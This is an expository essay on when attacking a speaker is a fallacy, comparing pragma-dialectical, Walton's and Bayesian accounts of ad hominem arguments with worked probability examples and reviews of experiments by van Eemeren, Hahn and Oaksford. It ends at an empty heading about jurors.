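# The Bayesian account of ad hominem arguments: when a speaker's reliability is evidence

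## When is an attack on the speaker a fallacy? The main answers

An ad hominem argument replies to a claim or an argument by attacking the person who made it. Modern logic textbooks list it among the fallacies, the common and deceptive mistakes in reasoning, and in public debate, calling a reply "ad hominem" usually means that it should not count. But people learn most of what they know from others, and they discount what known liars and obvious amateurs tell them. It would be strange if that were always a mistake. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about when attacking the speaker is a mistake.

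*Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2013) compares two cases. In the first, someone urges an acquaintance to invest in the speaker's own company, and a third person objects that the speaker is a sociopath. In the second, a doctor tells a patient to quit smoking, and a third person objects that the doctor smokes. Both objections attack the speaker and not the advice, but only the first should affect the listener's decision. Oaksford and Hahn, who are psychologists, attribute the difference to what the listener already knows. The harm of smoking is common knowledge, but an outsider knows almost nothing about the company, and a sociopath is likely to give self-serving advice.

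Writers usually sort attacks on the speaker into three forms. The abusive form attacks the speaker's character or competence, as in "Don't buy a Ford on his advice, he knows nothing about cars." The circumstantial form points to something in the speaker's situation that would lead them to say the same thing whether or not they believed it. For example, a man who recommends a firm as the best available might be married to the chief executive's daughter. Tu quoque, Latin for "you too", points to a clash between what the speaker says and does, and the usual example is a doctor who smokes but advises patients not to. The boundaries between these forms are loose. The philosopher John Woods remarks that calling someone a liar seems to fit both the abusive and the circumstantial form, and in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem* (2007) he doubts that the labels are worth much.

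More depends on what the speaker asks of the listener. Testimony is a claim that the listener is asked to believe because the speaker says it. A self-contained argument is one whose premises and steps the listener can check without trusting the speaker. "91 is not a prime number, because 7 times 13 is 91" is self-contained, since anyone can do the multiplication. Most real arguments mix the two. In an example from Woods, Sarah argues that Lou can't have been at dinner with another woman last night, since he had an appointment in Cambridge, and Harry answers that he saw them together. Harry's conclusion follows from what he says he saw, but whether Sarah should accept it depends entirely on whether she can trust his report.

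### Arguments that stand on their own

The textbook view is strongest for self-contained arguments, because whether premises support a conclusion doesn't depend on who states them. A valid proof is just as good when it comes from a scoundrel, so attacking the scoundrel only changes the subject. The attack is also easy to make, even for someone with no case. The logician W. S. Jevons illustrated the fallacy in 1882 with a solicitor's advice to a barrister: "No case; abuse the plaintiff's attorney." And if listeners may dismiss an argument because of who makes it, they can avoid any argument they don't like.

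Hitchcock (2007), in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, takes a modern example from *Logical Self-Defense*, a textbook by Ralph Johnson and Tony Blair. The political philosopher Allan Bloom had argued that rock music contributes to a climate of promiscuity. A reviewer in *Rolling Stone* called the criticism inane, mentioned that Bloom was a 56-year-old bachelor, and speculated about what he felt when he looked at Mick Jagger. Johnson and Blair object that none of this bears on Bloom's arguments, and they seem to be right.

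Johnson and Blair make exceptions for personal attacks on cited experts, on candidates for positions of public trust, and on anyone whose statement rests on their own word. The last exception covers much of what people tell each other, including the sociopath's investment advice. The investor needs a general principle for telling when a personal attack is relevant, and Johnson and Blair admit that they don't have one.

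### Attacks as moves in a discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, the founders of pragma-dialectics, define a fallacy as a breach of the rules of a critical discussion, in which the parties try to resolve a difference of opinion by methodical argument. In the confrontation stage, one party advances a standpoint and the other questions it. In the argumentation stage, the first party defends the standpoint with reasons. Under the freedom rule, neither party may stop the other from advancing or questioning a standpoint.

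The timing of an attack therefore matters. Suppose the doctor opens by saying that smoking is bad for you, and the patient retorts that the doctor smokes. On this theory the retort breaks the freedom rule, because it dismisses the standpoint before anyone has given a reason for or against it, and the discussion cannot continue. Now suppose a friend says that smoking is bad, the patient asks why, and the friend answers that a doctor said so. The patient may now point out that the doctor smokes, because the friend's appeal to authority makes the doctor's credibility one of the reasons for the standpoint, and the patient is entitled to test those reasons.

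Even critics of the theory such as Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, accept that silencing an opponent is bad for the truth as well as for agreement, because the strongest argument may then go unheard. They object that rules of procedure constrain content too little. Oaksford and Hahn give the example of an imaginary politician, Candidate Jones. A speaker could argue that Jones should not preach about family life because somebody once saw him quarrel with his wife, or because he cheats on her. Both are abusive attacks, and a speaker could make either at the same stage of the same debate, but the charge of cheating is plainly stronger.

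Pragma-dialecticians can reply that a legitimate move may fail to persuade and an illegitimate one may succeed. Van Eemeren and his co-workers distinguish how reasonable a move is from how persuasive it is, and their experiments asked people about reasonableness. The distinction seems right, but it means the theory leaves open how much a listener should believe after hearing an attack, whether or not the attack was legitimate.

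### Walton's questions and the weakest premise

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, came closer to the listener's problem. His argumentation schemes are common patterns of inference, each with critical questions for testing it. The scheme for ordinary testimony is the argument from a position to know. Suppose a visitor to a foreign city asks a stranger the way to the central station. The stranger, who is in a position to know the city, says the station is to the left, so the visitor may conclude for the time being that it is. Three critical questions can undermine that conclusion: whether the stranger really is in a position to know, whether the stranger is honest, and whether the stranger actually said that.

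Many ad hominem attacks are negative answers to one of these questions. "He knows nothing about cars" answers the question about knowledge, and "she is a sociopath" answers the one about honesty. The doctor's smoking is weak evidence against the doctor's knowledge or honesty, since smokers can know what smoking does and say so sincerely. Woods reports a longer list that Walton used elsewhere. It is a good checklist, covering a source's consistency, honesty, sincerity, reliability, moral character and judgement.

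To turn the checklist's answers into a verdict, Walton treats what a witness says and the witness's credibility as a linked argument, one whose premises support the conclusion only in combination. He rates a linked argument by its weakest premise, a rule he defends in a 1992 article that Hundleby (2024) reprinted in *The Douglas Walton Reader*. In a critical discussion, the doubter's job is to resist being persuaded, so the doubter looks for the premise that is easiest to challenge and cannot rationally be made to find the conclusion more plausible than that premise. Walton takes this deliberately conservative idea from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher.

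Bayesian critics object that the rule discards information. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) includes in its materials a claim that a new drug is safe. The speaker has read either that one experiment found no side effects or that fifty experiments found none, and the source is either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Suppose, for illustration, that a listener rates the email's credibility at 0.2, the case from one experiment at 0.4 and the case from fifty at 0.9. The rule gives the claim the value of its weakest premise, so when the source is the email, the claim gets 0.2 whether there were fifty experiments or one. An attack on the source can also make no difference. If the listener rates *Science* at 0.98 and an attack on the journal lowers that to 0.92, the verdict on the fifty experiments stays at 0.9.

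Walton discussed a simpler difficulty with the weakest-premise rule. Heads on the first toss of a coin and heads on the second are each as likely as not, but two heads in a row is less likely than either. He conceded that plausibility seems to follow probability in this case. The rule makes sense as advice to a debater whose job is to resist a conclusion, but it is too crude a guide to how much to believe it.

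### Is there a fallacy at all?

David Hitchcock argues that there is no ad hominem fallacy. He uses Trudy Govier's definition of a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that occurs fairly often in real arguments and is characteristically deceptive, and argues that each form of ad hominem fails to meet at least one part of it. The history of the term partly supports him. For centuries an argument ad hominem was an argument from premises that one's opponent had already conceded, and John Locke described it that way in 1689. Introductory textbooks did not settle on the personal attack and label it a fallacy until the first half of the twentieth century.

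Hitchcock treats tu quoque as a legitimate challenge to explain an apparent inconsistency. In a nineteenth-century example from Richard Whately, critics accuse a sportsman of barbarity for killing hares and trout for amusement, and the sportsman asks why they eat meat. The critics then have to say how killing for food differs from killing for sport, though the question doesn't prove that hunting is acceptable. Hitchcock regards circumstantial attacks as warnings. Hitchcock once asked a presenter what the audience should conclude from a slide saying that people with much to lose were behind most criticism of climate predictions. The presenter agreed that the point was to get the audience to scrutinise such criticism carefully, which is sensible advice. Hitchcock finds plain abuse, like the speculation about Bloom, objectionable, but argues that it can't be a mistake in reasoning because it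 isn't reasoning.

Hitchcock grants that using someone's bias to prove a position false would be an error, but he doesn't think real people commit it. Woods agrees, and calls the inference from "Harry is a liar" to "what Harry says is false" too egregious to tempt many. This empirical claim rests on little evidence. Hitchcock examines a handful of letters, a book review and a slide. These show that textbooks misread some of their own examples, but they are too few to show how people generally reason when they hear that a speaker is biased.

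*Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments* (Bondy 2015) gives a precise form of the error that Hitchcock and Woods describe. A rebutting attack tries to show that a claim is false, while an undercutting attack tries to show only that the reason offered for it is no good. Personal attacks generally fail as rebuttals, because an unreliable speaker is not reliably wrong, but they can succeed as undercutters. Heather Battaly had explained this through intellectual virtues, traits such as open-mindedness that make a person more likely to reach the truth. Bondy thinks ordinary standards of evidence can explain it without them. People are mostly cooperative, so an assertion is some evidence for what it asserts, and learning that the speaker is unreliable cancels that evidence. Virtue is also a poor measure of an argument, since closed-minded people sometimes give good arguments and open-minded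 people bad ones.

Bondy also argues that the attack can undercut premises a listener has accepted on trust, but normally not the step from premises to conclusion. A listener who accepts that step because the speaker vouches for it is relying on testimony rather than evaluating an argument. A difficulty arises when a speaker who enjoys tricking people offers an argument in which every stated premise is true, since a listener may well be right to withhold agreement. Tracy Bowell and Justine Kingsbury, whose analysis Bondy reports, reply that the suspicion falls on an unstated premise that other things are equal and the speaker has hidden nothing that matters. So even here the listener was relying on the speaker's word. The reply is persuasive, and it also means that some arguments that seem self-contained depend on trust in the speaker.

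### Attacks as evidence

The Bayesian view uses probability theory to measure how much evidence, if any, a personal attack cancels. In an early statement of this view, *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy* (2004), Korb applied Bayesian principles to a range of traditional fallacies and found more merit in them than logicians generally acknowledge. Hahn and Oaksford independently reached a similar position. In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), they developed a theory in which the strength of an argument depends on its content, and tested it on arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes. Hahn and colleagues (2009) and the ad hominem paper of 2013 extended the approach to speakers.

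The central tool is Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a degree of belief when new evidence comes in. The belief before the evidence is the prior, and the belief after it is the posterior. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. With beliefs written as odds, the theorem is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

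Suppose an investor gives a company a 20 percent chance of making a profit, which is odds of 1 to 4. An adviser recommends it. The investor believes that this adviser recommends 80 percent of the companies that go on to make a profit and 20 percent of those that don't, so the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives posterior odds of 1 to 1, so the investor now gives the company a 50 percent chance. The investor then learns that the adviser owns the company and is a sociopath who would have recommended it whatever its prospects. Since the recommendation was equally probable either way, the likelihood ratio drops to 1 and the investor's estimate returns to 20 percent.

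The attack lowers the investor's confidence in the company by 30 percentage points, but not below where it started. This is a numerical example of Bondy's undercutting attack. The recommendation would count against the company only if its likelihood ratio were below 1, meaning that the adviser was more likely to recommend a bad company than a good one. The same calculation applies to the smoking patient. If the patient starts out 99 percent sure that smoking is harmful, disregarding the doctor's word entirely lowers that confidence from about 99.7 percent back to 99 percent.

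Walton and others have complained that the method demands exact numbers that nobody has. Hahn and Oaksford reply that the numbers need only be as precise as the occasion requires, as when measuring a table, and that five rough grades from "very unlikely" to "almost certain" are often enough. A more serious objection is that priors are subjective, so two listeners can hear the same attack and reach different beliefs. Hahn and Oaksford regard this as a virtue, since people with different background knowledge should sometimes disagree. The two listeners can still agree on the likelihood ratio, and so on how strong the speaker's word was as evidence. Enough shared evidence will also bring their beliefs together, unless one of them started out certain, but in many everyday disputes there isn't enough and they continue to disagree. In 2006, Hahn and Oaksford were careful not to claim that probability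 theory had been shown to be a sufficient theory of argument strength.

The investor's case was also unusually simple, because the attack made the adviser's word worthless. Most attacks only make a listener somewhat less sure of a speaker. To model these attacks, Hahn and colleagues gave the speaker's reliability its own probability, which an attack can lower by a small or large amount.

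## How doubt about a speaker changes belief in a claim

An adviser tells an investor that a company will make a profit. Call the claim C and the adviser's assertion of it a. What the adviser says depends on what is true if they are reliable (R), but not if they are unreliable (not-R). The investor is unsure whether the adviser is reliable, so they give R a probability, P(R), or r for short. An attack on the adviser lowers r. The model that Oaksford and Hahn adopted from Hahn and colleagues gives the resulting fall in the investor's belief in C.

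### From reliability to belief

The listener doesn't know whether the speaker is reliable, so each half of the likelihood ratio is an average over the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(a|C) = P(a|C,R)P(R) + P(a|C,not-R)P(not-R)

P(a|not-C) = P(a|not-C,R)P(R) + P(a|not-C,not-R)P(not-R)

Oaksford and Hahn treat an unreliable speaker as a coin flip, who asserts C with probability .5 whether or not it is true. In the simplest version a reliable speaker is always right, and so asserts C with probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. With these values the two lines become

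P(a|C) = r + .5(1 − r) = (1 + r)/2

P(a|not-C) = .5(1 − r) = (1 − r)/2

and dividing the first by the second gives

likelihood ratio = (1 + r)/(1 − r)

The derivation assumes that the speaker's reliability doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. That is usually safe, since the side effects of a vaccine don't change the honesty of people who talk about it. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, mention an exception. The claim that people suffer from confirmation bias would, if true, make the speaker less reliable.

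The table applies the formula to a listener who starts undecided and to one who already leans towards the claim.

| Reliability r | Likelihood ratio | Belief from a prior of .5 | Belief from a prior of .8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .99 | 199 | .995 | .999 |
| .9 | 19 | .95 | .99 |
| .6 | 4 | .80 | .94 |
| .5 | 3 | .75 | .92 |
| .2 | 1.5 | .60 | .86 |
| 0 | 1 | .50 | .80 |

Oaksford and Hahn use the model to explain why an attack on the sociopath with a company to sell matters more than an attack on the doctor who smokes. They assume that listeners take a speaker to be telling the truth until they have a reason to doubt it, so r starts at .99. The investor knows nothing about the company and has a prior of .5. The adviser's claim raises the investor's belief to .995, and when the attack cuts r to .5, belief falls to .75. The patient has a prior of .8 that quitting is a good idea. The doctor's advice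 raises that to .999, and the same cut in r lowers it only to .92.

The attack lowers the investor's confidence by about 25 percentage points and the patient's by less than 8. The two attacks are equally strong when measured in odds, because each reduces the likelihood ratio from 199 to 3. The patient's confidence falls less because it never rested mainly on the doctor. This difference can affect what people do. Someone who acts only when at least 90 percent sure would still quit smoking but would no longer invest.

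The comparison also overstates how much the attack on the doctor should lower r, since smoking is only weak evidence of unreliability. If the doctor's smoking lowered r only to .9, the patient would still be 99 percent sure.

Oaksford and Hahn also plot a version that allows for mistakes by reliable speakers. In it, a reliable speaker asserts a true claim with probability .8 and a false one with probability .2. The undecided listener's belief in the claim then starts lower, at .80, and the attack still reduces it, to .65.

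### A ceiling and a floor

If r is .6 and the prior is .5, no argument from this speaker can raise belief above .8. There is a .4 probability that the speaker answers at random, and a random answer is "profit" half the time. The speaker therefore has a .2 chance of asserting "profit" even if the claim is false. Better evidence from the speaker can't reduce that .2, because it comes from doubt about the speaker.

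Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with messages of increasing strength. When the source is fully reliable, a message with a likelihood ratio of 99 raises an undecided listener's belief to .99, and one with a ratio of about ten trillion raises it to near certainty. When r is .6, the same increase in strength raises belief only from about .79 to .80. A speaker this doubted can barely raise belief further by adding evidence that the listener has to take on trust. A second, independent speaker helps far more. If that speaker also has an r of .6, the two ratios of 4 multiply to 16 and belief rises to .94.

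Doubt about a speaker cannot lower belief in a claim below the prior, because the ratio (1 + r)/(1 − r) never falls below 1. An attack can push belief lower only if it also gives separate evidence about the claim. For example, "He has been quietly selling his own shares" attacks the adviser, but it is also evidence about the company.

### When the listener can check

So far the listener has had only the speaker's word. Merdes and colleagues describe an older model, due to David Schum and Judea Pearl, with three levels:

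claim → evidence → report

Whether the claim is true affects what evidence there is, and what evidence there is affects what the speaker reports. The speaker's reliability matters only at the second arrow. A listener who can see the evidence directly has no need to infer it from the report, so doubts about the reporter drop out:

P(C|evidence, report) = P(C|evidence)

The evidence screens off the report, meaning that once someone knows the evidence, the report gives them no further reason to believe the claim. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery 90 percent of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should think it 9 percent likely that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should think it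 90 percent likely, whether or not they also know that it is night.

Yudkowsky then imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent, each of whom makes a surprising claim about rocks. While the listener has only their assertions, it is reasonable to believe the geologist and doubt the boy. But if both present full, equally good technical cases and the references check out, the geologist has at best a small advantage. This is why discrediting the author doesn't weaken a self-contained argument, such as the multiplication showing that 91 is not prime.

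One objection is that listeners check arguments badly. Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He says that a technical argument is only impressive noise to someone who can't follow it, and that judging a single step may take thirty years of experience. An example with invented numbers shows how much difference imperfect checking makes. Suppose that 90 percent of one source's arguments are sound, meaning that the premises are true and the conclusion follows, and only 50 percent of another's. The listener's check passes every sound argument and catches 90 percent of the flawed ones. Of every 100 arguments from the better source, all 90 sound ones pass, as does 1 of the 10 flawed ones, so an argument that passes is sound with probability 90/91, or .99. For the worse source, 50 sound arguments and 5 flawed ones pass, so the probability is 50/55, or .91. With a perfect check, both probabilities would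 be 1.

The check narrows the gap from 40 percentage points to 8. If it caught only half the flaws, the figures would be .95 and .67, and the source would still matter a good deal. Screening off is therefore a matter of degree, and the textbook rule that an argument should be judged on its merits alone is exactly right only for a listener who never misses a flaw. The example also assumes that both sources' flaws are equally easy to spot. A speaker who sets out to deceive will hide them, so an attack that exposes such a speaker is a reason to check the argument more carefully.

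### What the speaker left out

Even a perfect check covers only what the speaker chose to present. Suppose that a drug that works succeeds in 80 percent of trials and a useless one in 20 percent. A single successful trial then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises an undecided listener's belief that the drug works from .50 to .80. But suppose someone reveals that the manufacturer ran ten trials and would have published any success. A working drug is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten trials, and even a useless one will do so 89 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio therefore drops to about 1.1, which raises the listener's belief only to .53.

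The attack on the manufacturer matters even if the published trial is flawless and the listener has verified every figure in it, because the attack bears on how the trial reached the listener. Yudkowsky gives a related reason why authority never becomes completely irrelevant. He argues that an expert is more likely to know of any counterevidence, so the absence of counterevidence from an expert's case is stronger support for the claim.

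Weak praise can also lower belief in a claim because of what the speaker leaves out. Harris, Corner and Hahn study this effect in *Damned by Faint Praise* (2009), with examples such as a reference that commends someone for punctuality. Ordinary Bayesian updating seems unable to explain it, since positive evidence should only raise belief. They account for it by adding epistemic closure, roughly the assumption that the speaker would have mentioned anything better.

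Suppose a referee who knows a student well praises the student's intellect in 80 percent of letters for able students and 10 percent of letters for others. If a reader assumes the referee knows James well, a letter that doesn't mention his intellect has a likelihood ratio of .2/.9 and lowers the reader's belief that James is able from .5 to .18. If the reader then learns that the referee barely knew James, the omission is weak evidence and the belief goes back up. Discrediting a source weakens its evidence whether that evidence was for or against a claim, so here it helps James.

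### Is an unreliable speaker like a coin?

The floor depends on assuming that a speaker is at worst random. Bovens and Hartmann made the same assumption about scientific instruments in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002). In their model an instrument is either always right or a "randomizer", whose readings have nothing to do with the facts. A randomizer need not give positive and negative readings equally often. If an adviser's r is .5 and an unreliable adviser would recommend nine companies in ten, a recommendation raises an undecided investor's belief only from .5 to .68. If an unreliable adviser would recommend just one company in ten, it raises that belief to .92. A recommendation is weaker evidence when an unreliable adviser would recommend most companies anyway, but it never counts against the company.

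Bovens and Hartmann's model also lets a report change the listener's view of the source. In an example from Merdes and colleagues, Anna sees a distant acquaintance claim on social media that vaccination causes autism. Suppose she starts with a probability of .01 that the claim is true and .5 that the acquaintance is reliable. After reading the post, she should raise the first to about .03 and lower the second to about .02. Her trust in the acquaintance falls because she considers the claim so improbable, even though nobody has attacked the acquaintance.

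This feature has odd consequences. Bovens and Hartmann found that a second positive result from the same instrument can make a hypothesis less probable than it was after the first. This happens when the instrument was suspect from the start, tends to give positive readings if it is unreliable, and the tests are weak. Repeated positive results are then mainly evidence that the instrument is unreliable. They also found that two agreeing results from one instrument sometimes support a hypothesis better than two from separate instruments, contrary to the common view that varied evidence is stronger. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, traces part of this to the assumption that unreliable sources give random reports. If they are systematically biased instead, the common view holds.

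Erik Olsson's model drops the restriction altogether. Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, ask what should happen with speakers who are partly reliable and with systematic liars. Their listener spreads belief over every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong. For a single report only the average of that spread, t, matters:

likelihood ratio = t/(1 − t)

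A coin flip has a t of .5, so its reports don't change a listener's belief. Below .5 the ratio is less than 1, so the report is evidence for the opposite. If t is .2, the speaker's assertion lowers an undecided listener's confidence in the claim from .5 to .2. Olsson's *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2011) gives an example from Laputa, a computer simulation of people who exchange messages about a yes-or-no question. Sherlock Holmes, who is 52 percent sure of a claim, hears from his brother Mycroft that it is false. Sherlock's average trust in Mycroft is only .19, so his confidence in the claim rises to 82 percent.

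On this model an attack can push belief below the prior, and "he's a liar, so it's probably false" can be a good inference, but it requires a very unusual liar. Someone who reliably said the opposite of the truth would be as informative as an honest expert. Ordinary liars lie when it suits them and otherwise tell the truth, so a listener who doesn't know which they are doing has little reason to believe the opposite of what they say. Merdes and colleagues add that if systematic liars are rare, ignoring the possibility may make beliefs more accurate, because the listener never mistakes an honest speaker for one. The coin-flip model is the better default for most personal attacks, but it poorly describes a speaker with a known motive to mislead on the point at issue.

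### Learning whom to trust

If listeners could work out a speaker's reliability from the speaker's reports, they would have less need for attacks on the speaker. Merdes and colleagues tested whether listeners using the two models could do this. In their simulations, a listener began undecided about a claim and received ten reports on it from one source, updating both belief in the claim and trust in the source after each. The source's true accuracy ranged from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), and the researchers ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. They compared listeners using the two models with a listener who kept trust fixed at about two thirds, and scored each by how far the final belief was from the truth.

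In both models, listeners who revised their trust in a source were almost exactly as accurate as listeners whose trust stayed fixed. Neither model let listeners detect a consistent liar, although Olsson's can represent one. The listener has to begin with some trust, because in Olsson's model a listener whose trust is exactly .5 learns nothing from the source. But a mildly trusting listener cannot distinguish ten consistent lies from ten consistent truths, and each statement makes the next more credible.

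The researchers then told the listeners how often such claims are true. This helped Olsson's listener recognise some liars, but it still made large errors. When the claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, the listener relied so heavily on that expectation that it almost ignored the reports, and it did worse with highly accurate sources than it had without the extra information.

Olsson's own simulations had seemed more encouraging. Over 100 rounds, average belief in the truth rose by .29 in a society of truth-tellers and by .10 even in a society of liars, because people came to recognise the liars and took their claims as evidence for the opposite. But these people could compare the lies with the results of their own inquiries, which were right about three quarters of the time, whereas the listeners in the later study had only the source.

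Merdes and colleagues also found a problem that more data would not solve. After one report, belief in the claim and trust in the speaker become linked, since the claim is more likely to be true if the speaker is reliable. A listener who updates one report at a time and ignores this link can reach different conclusions when the same reports arrive in a different order, which is hard to defend as rational. A listener who considers all the reports together avoids this. But they argue that the final belief then depends on the listener's initial trust, and the revisions to trust along the way don't affect it. They conclude that neither model satisfactorily explains how to judge an unfamiliar source.

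The listener lacks information from outside the conversation about how far to trust the speaker. People know how far to trust a pregnancy test because others have compared past results with actual pregnancies. Hu and Ho reach a similar conclusion in *Common sense reasoning about credibility*. In their model, the listener infers a speaker's expertise and intentions together, and has to start from some knowledge that both parties share. A personal attack can sometimes provide the missing information. For example, an investor who is told that four of an adviser's last five tips lost money learns something about the adviser that a sixth tip could not reveal.

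## What experiments show about how people respond

The Bayesian model specifies how far an attack on a speaker should lower a listener's belief, but real listeners may not behave that way. Pragma-dialectical theorists suggest that listeners react to whether the attack broke a rule of discussion, such as the freedom rule. Researchers have tested the two ideas with different questions. Some asked participants how reasonable an attack was, and others asked how convinced someone should be after hearing it. The answers can differ because a person may think an attack breaks a rule and still trust its target less because of it.

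### How reasonable attacks seem

Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009), in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness*, gave 92 Dutch secondary-school students 48 short dialogues. In each, one speaker made a claim with a brief reason and another replied. The students rated the reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Thirty-six replies were personal attacks that broke the freedom rule, twelve of each of three forms. For example, the first speaker says a Ford drives better, and the second answers that the first doesn't understand cars. The remaining twelve replies broke no rule. In one, the first speaker claims to be a great driver, and the second replies that the first borrowed the car twice and damaged it both times.

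| Reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No rule broken | 5.29 |
| Tu quoque | 4.45 |
| Circumstantial attack | 3.90 |
| Abusive attack | 2.91 |

The students judged attacks more strictly in scientific discussions, where ratings averaged 3.22, than in political debates (3.94) or at the breakfast table (4.09). The researchers had described scientific discussion as the setting where being right matters more than persuading people.

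To test whether the students simply disliked rudeness, the researchers had another 47 students rate attacks that were rude but permitted. In one, a speaker calls someone untrustworthy and, when asked why, explains that the person had promised to keep a secret and then told the whole neighbourhood. Permitted direct attacks averaged 5.08 and rule-breaking ones 3.08, so rudeness can't be the whole explanation. A further 66 students rated politeness as well as reasonableness. The difference between abusive attacks and sound replies accounted for 33 percent of the variation in reasonableness ratings before the researchers adjusted for politeness, and 3 percent afterwards. The adjusted figure comes from a smaller set of dialogues, but the drop suggests that rudeness may be a large part of the explanation.

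The ratings also don't show that students were responding to a rule. A Bayesian would expect them to prefer an argument that cites two damaged cars, which are good evidence about someone's driving, to the bare assertion "you don't understand cars". When 24 students explained their ratings in writing, the researchers classed 62 answers as complaints about a broken rule and 64 as complaints about irrelevance. No student stated the general principle that people may advance or question any standpoint they like.

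The researchers told students to assume that both speakers always told the truth, which may have biased the results against personal attacks. In one dialogue, a scientist doubts that smoking causes lung cancer, and the other speaker objects that the tobacco industry sponsors the scientist's research. That objection matters much less if the scientist always tells the truth.

### Source and evidence together

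Hahn and colleagues asked about conviction instead, and varied the source of a claim without having anyone attack that source. In their first experiment, 97 school students in South Wales read short dialogues on four topics, including the safety of a new drug and the release date of a games console. The evidence was strong or weak (for the drug, fifty experiments or one), and its source was reliable or unreliable (*Science* or a junk email). The students rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the other person in the dialogue should be.

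The source's reliability and the strength of the evidence both had large effects on ratings. They also had a smaller interaction, as ratings were especially high when strong evidence came from a reliable source. The Bayesian model produces this pattern because doubt about a source limits how much its evidence should change someone's belief. Simply adding points for the source to points for the evidence would not produce it.

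The second experiment measured participants' own beliefs. The researchers asked 120 Cardiff undergraduates whether an energy drink called FIZZ would increase their energy, before and after they read a message in either a consumer watchdog's report or a junk email. The strongest message cited the drink's glucose content and scientific tests on athletes. A weaker one cited endorsements from a football team and a tennis player, and the weakest said the bubbles made the writers tingle. Source and content interacted again, but this time the source made a significant difference only to the endorsement message. The scientific message was about as persuasive in the junk email as in the watchdog's report.

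Hahn and colleagues consider this compatible with their model, in which the effect of a more reliable source can grow or shrink as the evidence gets stronger, depending on how convinced the listener already is. But a prediction that allows either result is hard to refute. The success of the scientific message is also hard to reconcile with the model, because readers of a junk email couldn't check the test results, and doubt about the sender should have limited how much they believed them. Perhaps the detail made the sender seem more credible, but the experiment didn't measure trust in the sender.

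### Does breaking a rule matter?

Oaksford and Hahn's experiment did include the attack. They adapted dialogues from the Dutch study and gave them to 32 psychology undergraduates at Birkbeck, University of London. In each dialogue, a listener gives an opinion on a claim after hearing someone argue for it, and a second person then attacks the arguer. For example, after hearing a man's argument, a listener says that Fords might drive better, and the second person replies that the man doesn't know the first thing about cars.

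Each participant read 16 dialogues, which covered the three forms of attack and a control. In each dialogue, the listener leaned for or against the claim, either strongly or weakly. Participants rated how convinced the listener should be after the attack, and later rated how strongly the listener had believed the opening statement. Average belief in the claim was .50 before the attack and .37 after it.

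The table compares the ratings with the model's predictions when the attack cuts the speaker's reliability from .99 to .5. The predictions come from the version of the model in which a reliable speaker sometimes makes mistakes.

| Listener's opening opinion | Rated belief, before → after | Model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for | .71 → .52 | .71 → .53 |
| Weakly for | .53 → .37 | .54 → .36 |
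| Weakly against | .48 → .34 | .50 → .32 |
| Strongly against | .29 → .25 | .35 → .20 |

The model accounts for 96 percent of the variation in these eight averages (R² = .96), but that is weaker support than it seems. Participants never said what the listener believed before hearing the argument, so Oaksford and Hahn adjusted four priors by hand, mainly to match the "before" ratings. The "after" ratings are therefore the real test. The model matches three of them well and, to the researchers' credit, uses the same two reliability values throughout. But for listeners who were strongly against the claim, the model predicts a fall of 15 percentage points, and the actual fall was 4.

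The control was also a personal attack. In it, a scientist says that her research has always been honest, and a second person replies that she has twice tampered with her results. Pragma-dialectics permits this attack because her integrity is the subject under discussion. If people discount attacks that break the rules, the control should have lowered belief more than the other attacks did. It lowered belief by about 15 points, compared with 16 for the circumstantial attack, 13 for tu quoque and 10 for the abusive attack. Oaksford and Hahn found no significant difference between the control and the other three attacks taken together, and concluded that people may not be sensitive to the freedom rule when they judge how convincing an attack is.

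A pragma-dialectician could reasonably reply that the listener in these dialogues is relying on someone else's word, which makes that person's credibility fair to question. On this reading, none of the attacks broke the freedom rule, so pragma-dialectics would also predict no difference from the control. Oaksford and Hahn considered this possibility, but they argue that the opening lines set up a disagreement, which places the attack in the confrontation stage, where the freedom rule forbids it. However, people can disagree openly while already relying on testimony as a reason, so the experiment doesn't settle the matter. With only 32 participants, it could also have missed a modest difference.

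The experiment used only one example of each form, so it cannot separate the effect of a form from the effect of its story. The circumstantial attack was that a woman recommending a contractor was the daughter-in-law of the firm's owner. The tu quoque was that a person criticizing someone's statistics had produced poor statistics too. The Dutch students had rated earlier versions of these attacks for reasonableness, giving 4.19 to the one about the contractor, 3.66 to the one about statistics and 3.29 to the one about cars. Attacks with higher ratings also lowered belief more, and the trend was statistically significant. Oaksford and Hahn take this as some evidence that reasonableness affects persuasion. But better evidence may make an attack seem both more reasonable and more convincing. For example, a family stake in a contractor is more informative than an unsupported charge of ignorance.

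Even the abusive attack, which the Dutch students considered unreasonable, lowered belief by 10 points. Van Eemeren and his co-workers never equated reasonable with persuasive, so this result doesn't contradict them. *The disguised 'abusive ad hominem' empirically investigated* (2012), as described in *Toward an experimental account of argumentation*, tries to explain why people condemn such attacks in experiments but often seem not to notice them in conversation. The proposed explanation is that people can mistake abuse for a legitimate question about someone's authority.

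### Telling jurors to ignore a witness's character

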